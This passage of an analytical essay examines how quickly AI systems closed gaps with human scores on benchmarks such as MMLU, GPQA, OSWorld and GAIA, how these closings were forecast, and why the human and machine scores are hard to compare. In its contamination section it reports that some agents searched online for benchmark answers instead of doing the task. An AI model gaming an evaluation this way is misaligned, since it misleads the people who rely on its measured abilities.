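OSWorld, from April 2024, is a useful sixth case alongside the five benchmarks of 2023. Its 369 tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document, test whether a system can operate a computer. Computer science students complete about 72% of them, typically in about two minutes each, according to Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index Report 2026*. The best early models completed about 12%.

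The months in the table run from the first score to the first known score at or above the human figure. A plus sign means the latest listed score was still slightly below the human figure.

| Benchmark | First score | Human figure | Gap (points) | Later score | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, from GPT-3 | 43.9% (September 2020) | 89.8% | 46 | 90.0% (December 2023) | 39 |
| MMLU, from GPT-4 | 86.4% (March 2023) | 89.8% | 3 | 90.0% (December 2023) | 9 |
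| GPQA Diamond | 39% (November 2023) | 81.2% | 42 | 87.7% (December 2024) | 13 |
| MMMU | 56.8% (November 2023) | 88.6% | 32 | 88.2% (February 2026) | 27+ |
| OSWorld | 12% (April 2024) | 72.4% | 60 | 72.6% (end of 2025) | 20 |
| WebArena | 14.4% (July 2023) | 78.2% | 64 | 74.3% (early 2026) | 30+ |
| GAIA | 15% (November 2023) | 92% | 77 | 92.4% (by April 2026) | 29 |

Several of these dates depend on how the models were tested. Google reported the 90.0% on MMLU for its Gemini Ultra model, which made 32 attempts at each question. Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, below GPT-4, when it was tested with the method OpenAI had used for GPT-4, which gave the model five sample questions and allowed a single answer. In 2024, models passed 90% without repeated attempts.

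The GPQA row uses GPT-4's score on the full set as a stand-in for its score on Diamond. OpenAI's o3 was the first model to outscore the experts, and the best score reached 93% in 2025. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) says the test had "remarkable staying power" but is now clearly saturated, meaning the best systems score too close to the ceiling to tell apart.

On MMMU, o3 passed the weakest student's score of 76.2%, and GPT-5.1 later passed the middle student's 82.6% in November 2025. The best student still leads the best AI score by 0.4 points, or about four questions.

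Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* first gave the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 as 66.3%, the same figure Stanford HAI gives, but later corrected it to 72.6%. The corrected score is higher than the students' score by about one task.

GAIA's closing date is the hardest to interpret. Two entries on the official leaderboard had reached 92.36% by mid-April 2026, according to the tracking website Steel.dev. Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* lists a score of 93.36% from June 3, which is only three more correct answers out of 301. The top entries combine models from several companies. Simpler systems score lower on GAIA's 165 public questions:

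- 74.5% in September 2025, on a Princeton leaderboard that runs many models in the same two agent programs, as *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes
- 81.2% in August 2026, in *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026)
- 76.4% in October 2026, in *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026)

Someone who counts only such systems would say that the GAIA gap was still open in autumn 2026, at 11 to 16 points.

### Widths and waiting times

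A wider gap did not always take longer to close. MMMU's gap was narrower than GPQA's but took more than twice as long to nearly close. OSWorld's gap was almost twice as wide as MMMU's, yet it closed in less time.

GPT-4's 3-point gap on MMLU took nine months to close if one counts Gemini Ultra's score, which used 32 attempts per question, and more than a year otherwise. The 42-point gap on GPQA took 13 months. Which gap closed faster depends on whether the Gemini score counts, but the GPQA gap was twelve times as wide and took about as long in either case.

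On the other hand, the two widest gaps, on WebArena and GAIA, were among the slowest. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. The rank correlation between width and time is 0.37 if MMLU's gap starts with GPT-3, and about a quarter of random orderings would give a correlation at least that high. If MMLU's gap starts with GPT-4, the correlation rises to 0.77, which about one random ordering in twenty would match. Both figures treat the two open gaps as if they had closed on the date of the latest score. Six benchmarks can't settle the question, because the result changes this much with the starting point chosen for one of them.

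The six gaps aren't independent either. The same few companies' models closed all of them, and the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 raised scores on most of the tests at once. A gap that opened in 2023 may have taken two years to close mainly because reasoning models were still a year away.

The choice of tests also matters, because all six are well-known benchmarks on which models improved a great deal. Stanford HAI also reports on a 2025 contest for household robots in simulated homes, where the best entry completed 12% of the tasks. But the ARC-AGI-3 games started with a gap of more than 99 points, and most of it closed within six months.

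GAIA's three levels allow a fairer test because they share the same kind of question, annotators and scoring. GPT-4 with plugins trailed people by 64, 82 and 87 points on Levels 1, 2 and 3. The strongest agent on the Princeton leaderboard trailed by 12, 19 and 22 points, according to *Agent Behavior as Code*. The June 2026 entry on the official leaderboard beat people by 4 points at Level 1 but only just matched them at Levels 2 and 3. Among similar tasks, a wider gap therefore seems to take longer to close. This helps little in comparing GAIA with MMLU, because the tasks, people and scoring all differ.

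### Why percentage points mislead

Benchmark scores often follow an S-curve over time, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. If most questions on a test are about equally hard, a small improvement can take a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them. The same improvement can therefore add 2 points at one stage and 40 at another.

Converting the scores to log-odds corrects for this by stretching the scale near 0% and 100%. For GAIA, the 2023 scores become:

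GPT-4 with plugins: ln(0.15 / 0.85) ≈ −1.7

People: ln(0.92 / 0.08) ≈ +2.4

The gap is therefore about 4.2 units. On this scale, going from 1% to 15% is a gain of 2.9 units, while going from 15% to 50% is a gain of only 1.7, although it looks much larger on a chart of percentages. If a benchmark's scores follow a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, their log-odds rise in a straight line, which makes them easier to extrapolate.

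Multiple-choice tests need another correction. On GPQA, a model that knows nothing still scores about 25%. If it knows a share of the answers and guesses the rest at random, that share is:

share known = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

Corrected for guessing, GPT-4's score falls from 39% to about 19%, and the experts' score falls from 81.2% to about 75%. The gap grows from 42 points to 56, or from 1.9 to 2.6 units in log-odds. The formula is a simplification, since a test taker who can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time without knowing the answer.

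With MMLU's gap measured from GPT-3's score and the multiple-choice tests corrected for guessing, the six gaps keep the same order on the new scale, from MMMU at 2.0 units to GAIA at 4.2. The rank correlation between a gap's width and the time it took to close therefore stays at 0.37.

### Forecasting GAIA from its first scores

Suppose someone in April 2024 wanted to predict when AI would reach 92% on GAIA. GPT-4 with plugins had scored 14.6% in November 2023, and Song and colleagues had just reported 25.9% for their system, MMAC-Copilot.

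A straight-line forecast extends the gain of 11.3 points in five months, or about 2.3 points a month. At that rate, closing the remaining 66-point gap would take another 29 months, until September 2026. The line would pass 100% in early 2027, but a score above 100% is impossible.

The log-odds forecast extrapolates from the rise from −1.77 to −1.05, which is 0.14 units a month. At that rate, the remaining 3.5 units would take about 24 months, until spring 2026. The leaderboard entries reached the human figure by mid-April 2026, so this forecast was almost exactly right.

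It was also lucky. Song and colleagues list another system, FRIDAY, which another team had released in February 2024 and which scored 24.3%. Forecasts that start from FRIDAY's score are much earlier:

| Scores used | Straight line | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 14.6% (November 2023) and 25.9% (April 2024) | September 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| 14.6% (November 2023) and 24.3% (February 2024) | November 2025 | July 2025 |

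Changing the second score by 1.7 points and its date by two months moves each forecast by about ten months. Even the forecast that got the final date right implied a score of only 59% for February 2025, and the straight line implied 48%, while OpenAI's Deep Research scored 67% that month.

Measuring a gap in log-odds doesn't show how fast it will close. When GAIA came out, there were no earlier scores on it, so a forecaster would have had to use the rate of progress on another benchmark. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, MMLU scores, corrected for guessing, had risen by about 0.09 log-odds units a month. At that rate, GAIA's 4.2-unit gap would have taken four years to close, until November 2027. GPQA scores then rose by about 0.24 units a month between GPT-4 and o3. At that rate, GAIA's gap would have closed by May 2025. The two rates give dates two and a half years apart for the same gap.

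### What did and did not slow saturation

Studies of many benchmarks can show what else affects how long a benchmark lasts. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks for language models. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest result observed. The definition doesn't use human scores, so a benchmark on which models beat people can still be unsaturated if it separates the top models from each other.

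To measure saturation, they compare the best score with the fifth-best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the differences between the top five scores are small enough that chance could explain them. A value of at least 0.7 counts as high saturation, and at least 0.9 as very high.

The index can be calculated for GAIA, though it was not among the 60 benchmarks. In April 2026, the best score on its leaderboard was 92.4% and the fifth-best was 90.7%, a difference of 1.7 points. With a standard error of 9.4 points, R is 0.18 and the index is 0.97, so GAIA counts as very highly saturated.

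That standard error is large because the method replaces the number of questions with its square root, to stop huge benchmarks from dominating the results. GAIA's 301 private questions count as only 17. If all of them counted, the standard error would be 2.3 points and the index would be 0.59, which is only moderate. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, the ranking of the 60 benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. Their main result, that 29 of the 60 show high or very high saturation, is therefore a rough count.

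They then checked which features went with lower saturation:

| Feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Keeping the test questions private | No clear difference (8 private benchmarks, 52 public) |
| Open-ended answers instead of multiple choice | No clear difference |
| Varied questions instead of templates | No clear difference |
| Several languages instead of English only | Less saturation, but these benchmarks were also 16 months younger on average |
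| Questions written by experts | Less saturation at similar ages, though age still muddies the comparison |
| More questions | Less saturation |
| Recent release | Somewhat less saturation |

The finding on private questions is the most surprising, because developers often keep questions private to make a test last. But eight private benchmarks is a small sample, and keeping a test private can still prevent cheating even if it doesn't delay saturation.

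Part of the advantage of large tests comes from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error and so a lower index for the same difference in scores. The effect of age is also modest. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and that trend was not statistically significant on its own. But age had one of the most consistent effects when Akhtar and colleagues analyzed all the features together.

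None of the study's hypotheses concerned how far the first models trailed people, so it doesn't directly test whether wide gaps last longer. Its index also can't fully distinguish a solved benchmark from one on which progress has stalled, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. Five models stuck at 40% would look as saturated as five at 95%. On GAIA in 2023 and the ARC-AGI-3 games in early 2026, scores were low and close together, but a new kind of model soon spread them out again.

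The Epoch AI article on reasoning benchmarks discusses how to design a new test that will last. Benchmarks were typically text-only, with easily graded answers and tasks that human experts could do better than AI within a few hours. Models now do well on nearly everything of that kind, so a new benchmark must drop at least one of those features. In one informal example, Epoch's staff photographed the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The top models got about 40% right. People seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour, though Epoch didn't measure this carefully.

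### Forecasts of scores on MATH and MMLU

In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of scores on several benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics contests. The best score on MATH was 6.9% at the time. The median forecast for 2025 was 52%, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high.

A Google model scored 50.3% on MATH in 2022, three years earlier than forecast. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt wrote that he would very likely have given a result this high less than a 5% chance. By early 2025, models scored about 97% on a 500-problem subset of MATH.

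The forecasters correctly expected that a gap of more than 40 points could narrow enough for models to solve half the problems, but they underestimated the rate. Their forecast implied a gain of about 0.06 log-odds units a month, and the actual rate in the first year was about four times that.

In July 2022, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the following June. He reported in *AI forecasting two years in* that these had gone much better, with the MATH result at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result at his 66th, both near the middle of his expectations. A reader's comment on *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* cites another median forecast of 83% for MMLU in 2023, a few points below GPT-4's 86.4%. By mid-2022, forecasters could learn from the surprise on MATH and had to look only one year ahead.

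### Forecasts for the end of 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, later ran a larger test by asking people to predict benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's review of the results covers 421 forecasters, nearly three-quarters of whom had some professional or academic experience in AI. The last column of the table gives the gains in log-odds, not corrected for guessing.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Actual | Gain in log-odds |
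|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 3.5 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 2.1 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.2 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | – |

RE-Bench has seven open-ended problems, such as making a piece of code run faster. The code a participant starts with scores 0 and a solution by human experts scores 1, but scores can go above 1.

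The median forecast was nearly exact on two benchmarks, too low by 13 and 20 points on two others, and too high by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified. Some forecasters who overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score had argued that scores rise fast once a benchmark reaches the steep part of its S-curve. They were right that the curve has a steep part, but they expected it to last longer than it did.

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7%. About two-thirds of the participants answered after the announcement, when they had these scores to help them, according to figures in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Measured in log-odds, o3 accounts for nearly four-fifths of the gain on FrontierMath. A smooth annual rate can therefore come mostly from a single jump, and it is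 hard to predict when such a jump will happen.

The table also shows that scores on different benchmarks rose at different rates in the same year, with the same companies leading. FrontierMath scores rose almost three times as far in log-odds as SWE-bench scores. FrontierMath also started much lower, so in these data the widest gap narrowed the most.

People who expected very advanced AI by 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but they were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that someone who thinks benchmarks leave out most of what matters can expect fast progress on them and still expect AGI to be decades away. The forecasters were less accurate about revenue than about benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion.

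### Adding time for what a benchmark leaves out

Some forecasters try to estimate how long AI will take to master what benchmarks leave out. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, drew on a method called "benchmarks and gaps". The "gaps" are differences between benchmarks and real work, not between human and AI scores.

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used the method to predict when the first superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at the leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Such an AI would be narrower than AGI, but they expected it to speed up AI research substantially.

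Lifland and Jurkovic first estimated when AI would saturate RE-Bench, using five of its seven problems. They defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly the level of the best human on these tasks. They fitted an S-curve to past scores and got a date in 2026. To fit the curve, they had to guess the highest possible score, but changing that guess by 0.25 moved the date by only about half a year.

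They then listed what a system that had saturated RE-Bench would still lack and estimated how long each item would take at the 2024 rate of progress. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same. The table gives their median estimates in months.

| What is still missing | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
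| Working with very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests and clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Handling several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Reaching the required cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything they had not thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum** | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

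The sums are only a rough guide to the forecasts, because the full model also assumes that AI will increasingly speed up AI research. Its median dates for a superhuman coder were 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, the FutureSearch forecasters roughly accepted the date for saturating RE-Bench. The four- or five-year disagreement was therefore almost entirely about what happens after saturation, for which there were few or no scores to extrapolate.

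The individual estimates were extremely uncertain. Lifland's 80% range for working without ready-made tests ran from less than a month to almost four years. In May 2025, after criticism of the model, he moved its median from 2028 to 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2095.

#### How these forecasts have held up

AI scores on RE-Bench had reached 1.13 by the end of 2025, well short of 1.5, but the forecast that the benchmark would be saturated in 2026 still had a year to come true. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had expected faster progress on RE-Bench, though both ranked in the top tenth of survey respondents overall.

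*AI 2027* also predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports an actual score of 74.5% and calls progress on that benchmark surprisingly slow.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier models with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. Much of the change came from lower expectations of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

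In February 2026 the project estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) raised this to between 70% and 90%. Steinhardt's first forecasters, by contrast, had predicted far slower progress than occurred, so the forecasts as a whole don't show a consistent bias in either direction.

#### Gaps that nobody has listed

A critic in *Comments on AI 2027* objects that this kind of forecast has a poor track record. The critic argues that people have weak intuitions about which abilities a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. A respondent in the same discussion argues that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from superhuman coding or AGI than RE-Bench is, but concedes that people once thought solving chess would require AGI.

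Lifland and Jurkovic allowed for this problem by including a row for anything they had not thought of. FutureSearch gave that row 14.7 months, nearly five times as long as Jurkovic did. It's hard to say which estimate was closer, because nobody can measure progress on a gap before identifying it. Once someone identifies the gap and builds a good test for it, that test becomes another benchmark, and forecasters can start estimating how fast the gap is closing.

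## Whether the human and machine scores can be compared

A ten-point error in either the human or the machine score causes a ten-point error in the gap. The 2023 comparisons had flaws in both scores. Some of these flaws made GPT-4 look further behind people than it was, and others made it look closer.

### Which people to compare with

The same AI score can give very different gaps, depending on which human score it is compared with. A minus sign in the table means the model scored higher. The last two rows use the later GPT-4o because OpenAI published its score on the Diamond subset of GPQA.

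| Benchmark and AI score | Human figure | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GPT-4: 86.4% | Experts, estimated: 89.8% | 3 |
| | Untrained online workers: 34.5% | −52 |
| MMMU, GPT-4V: 56.8% | Best student: 88.6% | 32 |
| | Middle student: 82.6% | 26 |
| | Worst student: 76.2% | 19 |
| GPQA, full set, GPT-4: 39% | Experts, discounting clear mistakes: 74% | 35 |
| | Experts: 65% | 26 |
| | Skilled non-experts: 34% | −5 |
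| GPQA Diamond, GPT-4o: 50.6% | Original expert validators: 81.2% | 31 |
| | Experts whom OpenAI recruited: just under 70% | 19 |

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the human score on MMLU by assuming a near-top exam result in every subject. GPT-4 would have trailed by less than 3 points, or led, if it had been compared with a typical doctor on the medical questions and a typical lawyer on the legal ones.

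Whether a model counts as human-level on MMMU depends on which student it is compared with. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports a score of 78.2% for o1, the company's first reasoning model, and calls it the first model to be "competitive with human experts" on the test. That score is 2 points above the worst student's and 10 points below the best student's.

The two Diamond figures differ mainly in how the experts came to answer the questions. The original validators' score is too high because Diamond keeps only questions they got right, sometimes by luck. OpenAI avoided this by recruiting other experts with PhDs to answer the same questions. They scored just under 70%, according to the news report in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

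The difference of about 11 points roughly shows how much the selection raised the baseline, though OpenAI's experts may also have been weaker or less motivated. The choice of baseline also changes which model first beat the experts. In September 2024, o1 passed OpenAI's group with 77.3%, but the first model to pass the validators' figure was o3, three months later.

Using the validators' score therefore overstates the gap on Diamond. Using the full set's 65%, as Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* does, understates it and would put GPT-4o only 14 points behind.

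### How GAIA's 92% came about

Mialon and colleagues had two new annotators answer each of 623 draft questions. A draft counted as valid if both gave the question writer's answer, or if one did and the other had made a mistake. About 68% of the drafts passed, ranging from 75% at Level 1 to 47% at Level 3, and the team repaired or removed the rest.

The human score covers only valid questions, and a question counted as valid only if at least one of the two annotators answered it correctly. The score therefore could not have fallen below 50%. If both annotators got a good question wrong, it was excluded and their mistakes did not lower the score.

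The size of this effect depends on whether the annotators tended to fail on the same questions. If each one fails on a share q of good questions, independently of the other, then

measured error rate = q / (1 + q)

The measured error rate was 8%, which makes q about 8.7%. People would then have scored 91% instead of 92%. The correction is larger if nearly everyone fails certain questions, as seems likely at Level 3.

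Even if every failed draft was the annotators' fault, they would still have given the writer's answer at least 63% of the time (68% × 92%), which is 48 points above GPT-4's score. The validation rule inflated the 77-point gap, but by at most about 29 points.

Also, the 92% human score covers only the drafts that were valid as first written, about 424 of them. The published benchmark has 466 questions, so the score leaves out at least 42, which must be repaired drafts or come from elsewhere.

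### What people could see and use

People's scores also depend on test conditions. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this using 960 questions about images, drawn from ten benchmarks. They reduced each question to two options and varied how long people saw the image and whether they read the question first.

People scored 66.9% when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. The difference reached 24 points on one of the ten benchmarks. Of the 20 AI models in the study, 13 beat the human score under the first condition, but only 6 beat it under the second.

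Readers usually can't check how much time people were given, although a benchmark team is unlikely to have allowed only 80 milliseconds. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports that introduced image benchmarks. Of these, 52 had no human score, and another 28 had a score but no number of participants. Only one report stated a time limit.

Even the best conditions in the experiment held people back on some questions. V*, which tests small details in large images, has a published human score of 99%, but people in the experiment scored 61% with unlimited viewing time, where guessing gives 50%. They saw each image at a fixed size and could not zoom in. Three-quarters of the questions that the strongest models got right and most people missed came from the three benchmarks with the finest detail. A human baseline from a small screen therefore makes people's lead look too small, or puts the AI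 ahead where people who could magnify the images would beat it.

Unlike GPT-4V, the students who took MMMU could consult their textbooks, which makes the gap between their scores look too wide. GPT-4V was presumably trained on many textbooks, but recalling a formula is harder than looking it up.

### Getting the best performance from a model

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, software and computing time that testers use to get a model's best performance. On GAIA, plugins raised GPT-4's score from 4% to 15%, while AutoGPT raised it only to 5%.

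The answer to one question is the city where some Vietnamese specimens described in a 2010 paper ended up. Without tools, GPT-4's reply was that it could not browse the internet. With a browsing tool, it searched for the paper and found the right answer, Saint Petersburg. A person without a web browser would have failed too, so GPT-4's score with plugins is the fairer comparison with people who had web access.

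Mialon and colleagues picked the plugins by hand, and an ordinary user might have chosen worse, so the 15% score may be too high for what people got from GPT-4 in practice. But it is probably too low as an estimate of what the model could have done with better software. The plugins were new and unstable, and some disappeared from the store during the study. GPT-4 also spent about 40 seconds on an average Level 1 question, while people spent nearly seven minutes.

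#### One model in two programs

Later models show how much the software can matter. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project at Princeton ran the same models on GAIA's 165 public questions in two agent programs. One, the HAL Generalist Agent, is a general-purpose program, and the other, Open Deep Research, specializes in web research. These are some of the scores on the project's page *GAIA Benchmark*:

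| Model | HAL Generalist Agent | Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning effort | 64.2% | 35.8% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning effort | 58.2% | 47.9% |
| o4-mini, high reasoning effort | 54.5% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.4% | 28.5% |

Claude trailed people by 28 points in one program and by 56 in the other, at almost the same cost ($122 and $114). Each score comes from a single run on 165 questions, so chance could easily shift it by about 4 points. That could explain the small difference for o4-mini at high effort, but not Claude's 28-point difference.

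Across the project's nine benchmarks, raising a model's reasoning effort lowered its accuracy in most of the comparisons. A tester who tries one program with one setting finds a score that the model can reach, but another program or setting may produce a much higher one. Poor elicitation makes the gap between human and AI scores look too wide, and nobody can be sure of having found the best program.

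The problem is much smaller for multiple-choice tests, where the software does little. Epoch AI compared the GPQA Diamond scores of eight leading developers' models with the scores from its own runs. The largest difference was 2.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

#### Best runs, teams of models and repeated attempts

Testers can also make the gap look too narrow on GAIA's official leaderboard by reporting only their best run, as Hugging Face says its own team did. If a system's scores varied with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten runs would be about 2.3 points above its average, which is more than the top entry's 1.4-point lead over people.

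That entry also combines four models: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, a mathematics model and a small model that, judging by its name, directs the others. The human figure, by contrast, is the average for individuals working alone. On every valid question, at least one of the two annotators was right, so a pair who could always tell which answer was correct would have scored 100%.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 50.6% to 56.1% when it counted the model's most common answer in 64 attempts at each question. On the AIME mathematics contest, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with the most common answer in 64 attempts, and 93% when a scoring program chose the answer from 1,000 attempts.

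A version of o1 attempted the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same limits as the human contestants, with ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem. It scored 213 points, better than about half of them. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. Only the first score is comparable with the contestants' results. The higher score shows that the model could find much better solutions if an external check identified which ones worked.

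### Errors in the questions

Some benchmark questions have no right answer, or the answer key gives the wrong one. A review of nine benchmarks checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each and found between 2 and 42 of them invalid. Stanford HAI appears to have misread these counts as percentages, reporting that between 2% and 42% of questions were invalid, with the highest figure for the school mathematics problems of GSM8K.

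In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty benchmark questions. They reasoned that if a benchmark measures one ability, models that get one question right should tend to get the others right too. When a question doesn't fit this pattern, its answer key may be wrong, because the best models then lose the point and weaker ones sometimes gain it. For each benchmark, reviewers with relevant knowledge checked the 50 questions that fitted worst. They judged 42 of the 50 (84%) from GSM8K invalid, and 2 of the 50 from MMLU's high school mathematics.

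The reviewers found 45 invalid questions among the 1,349 in the eight MMLU subjects they covered, so at least 3.3% of those questions are invalid. For GSM8K, an earlier revision had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid and the new review added 16, so at least 10% are invalid. Neither 42% nor 84% is an estimate of the share of invalid questions in GSM8K as a whole.

Some MMLU questions have no correct answer because someone cut the options from five to four and removed the right one. Others refer to a missing photograph, and in one, the answer marked correct is that blood lactate falls during intense exercise. On GSM8K, the grading program was often at fault. On one problem, it accepted $7 but rejected $7.00.

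#### What errors do to the gap

If people and models take the same flawed test, the errors pull both scores down and shrink the gap. Suppose a share e of four-option questions have the wrong answer in the key. Someone who knows everything then scores only 1 − e. Someone who picks a wrong option on one of these questions matches the key by luck one time in three. The result is:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − 4e/3)

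With 5% of the keys wrong, a true gap of 30 points would look like 28.

Errors in a benchmark's questions can widen the gap if they affect only the model's score. Hendrycks and colleagues based their MMLU estimate for experts largely on results from the original exams, so mistakes in copying the questions lowered GPT-4's score but not the experts'. If 3.8% of the questions were bad and GPT-4 lost the point on all of them, it got 89.8% of the good ones right, the same as the estimate for experts. The known minimum of 3.3% is close to that, although it covers only eight of the 57 subjects, and GPT-4 probably gained some points on bad questions. A 3-point gap on MMLU is therefore too small to show that GPT-4 was behind the experts.

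GAIA has the same imbalance, since the human score counts only valid questions, while any errors left in the final test lower the AI systems' scores. A few bad questions make little difference to a gap of 77 points, but a large one when scores approach the maximum. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for example, ranked third from last among the models tested on GSM8K before its revision and second afterwards.

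A model can exceed the ceiling of 1 − e when a question is merely badly written, because it can guess what the writer meant. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that on GSM8K and three other tests, the share of flawed questions was larger than leading models' reported error rates. The models must therefore have given the expected answer to some flawed questions, perhaps because they guessed the intended meaning or had seen the answers before.

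### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It raises the model's score without making the model more capable, so it makes the gap between human and machine ability look smaller than it is.

Contamination probably affected the 2023 gaps unequally. MMLU had been public since 2020, and its questions came from free websites. GAIA appeared in November 2023, and GPT-4 gave January 2022 as its knowledge cutoff in one of its answers on that test. GPT-4 could therefore have memorized MMLU questions but not GAIA's, which may explain part of why the gap was 3 points on MMLU and 77 points on GAIA.

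A rough calculation limits how large that part could be. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that uses language models to look for flaws in multiple-choice tests, flagged 45% of MMLU questions as contaminated. In the worst case, GPT-4 had memorized every one of them. Its score on the rest would then have been:

(86.4 − 45) / 55 ≈ 75%

Under this extreme assumption, GPT-4 would trail the estimated experts by about 15 points instead of 3, but it would still lead the untrained workers by 41 points. Most of the contrast with GAIA would therefore remain.

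The true effect is probably much smaller, because a model doesn't remember everything it has read. In the same analysis, models did better on the flagged MMLU questions than on the others, as they would if they had memorized some of them. But on two of the other four tests, they did slightly worse on the flagged questions. Even the MMLU result may not come from memorization, because a question about a famous fact, for example, can be both easy and widely copied.

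A controlled experiment would separate these explanations. Researchers would write new questions of the same kind, confirm that people find the old and new sets equally hard, and give both to a model. If the model did worse on the new set, the difference would be due to its having seen the old one. Melanie Mitchell ran a small version of this experiment when she reworded a business school question, but she used only one question and had no human control group.

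Models that can browse the web can look up answers they haven't memorized. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that some of its agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of doing the task. GAIA wasn't among the four benchmarks whose logs were examined, but the answers to its public questions are online too. Hugging Face has closed the leaderboard for those questions as "no longer informative" and accepts entries only for the 300 or so with private answers. Scores on the public questions, including those in the table of agent programs, are therefore more open to doubt.

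### A fair comparison

A fair comparison on GAIA would start with the 466 final questions, after someone had checked them for errors. People who had no part in the checking would answer all of them with the same web access as the AI system, and the same program would score both. Testers would choose the system's software using other questions, then run the system several times and report the average score. They would also search its logs for signs that it had looked up the answers.

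Reporting standards partly address whether human and machine scores can be compared. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives 10 points for stating a human score and 15 for also explaining how the team obtained it. A bad baseline can still get full marks if it is clearly described. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on tests of chemical and biological abilities, is stricter: reports should state the uncertainty in the human score and any differences between the tests that people and the AI took. For image tests, Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first, giving them as long as they want, and letting them zoom in wherever details matter.

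Some closed and nearly closed gaps would look less certain if the human scores were reported with their uncertainty. On WebArena, five students completed 78.2% of 170 tasks. Given the chance involved in which tasks they got, their true rate could be anywhere from about 72% to 84%, and five people are a small sample of human ability. The best AI score of early 2026, 74.3%, is inside that range, so nobody can tell whether AI still trails humans on this benchmark. GAIA's human score comes from about 850 answers and is uncertain by at least 2 points either way, which is more than the top AI entry's lead over it.

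Whether a comparison is fair also depends on what someone wants to know. Testers who want to learn whether AI can do a kind of task at all can reasonably combine four models and make many attempts, as long as they don't use the answer key to choose among the answers. Someone deciding whether to hand work to an AI assistant needs the first-attempt score of the system they would use, at a price they would pay.

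## Whether human-level scores carry over to dependable work

An employer can't judge how far to rely on an AI system from its first-attempt score alone. The best AI systems on the GAIA benchmark now score about 92%, the same as people. If closing that gap meant reaching AGI, those systems should also do people's work as dependably as people do, succeeding repeatedly and at whole jobs as well as short questions.

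### Success over a chain of tasks

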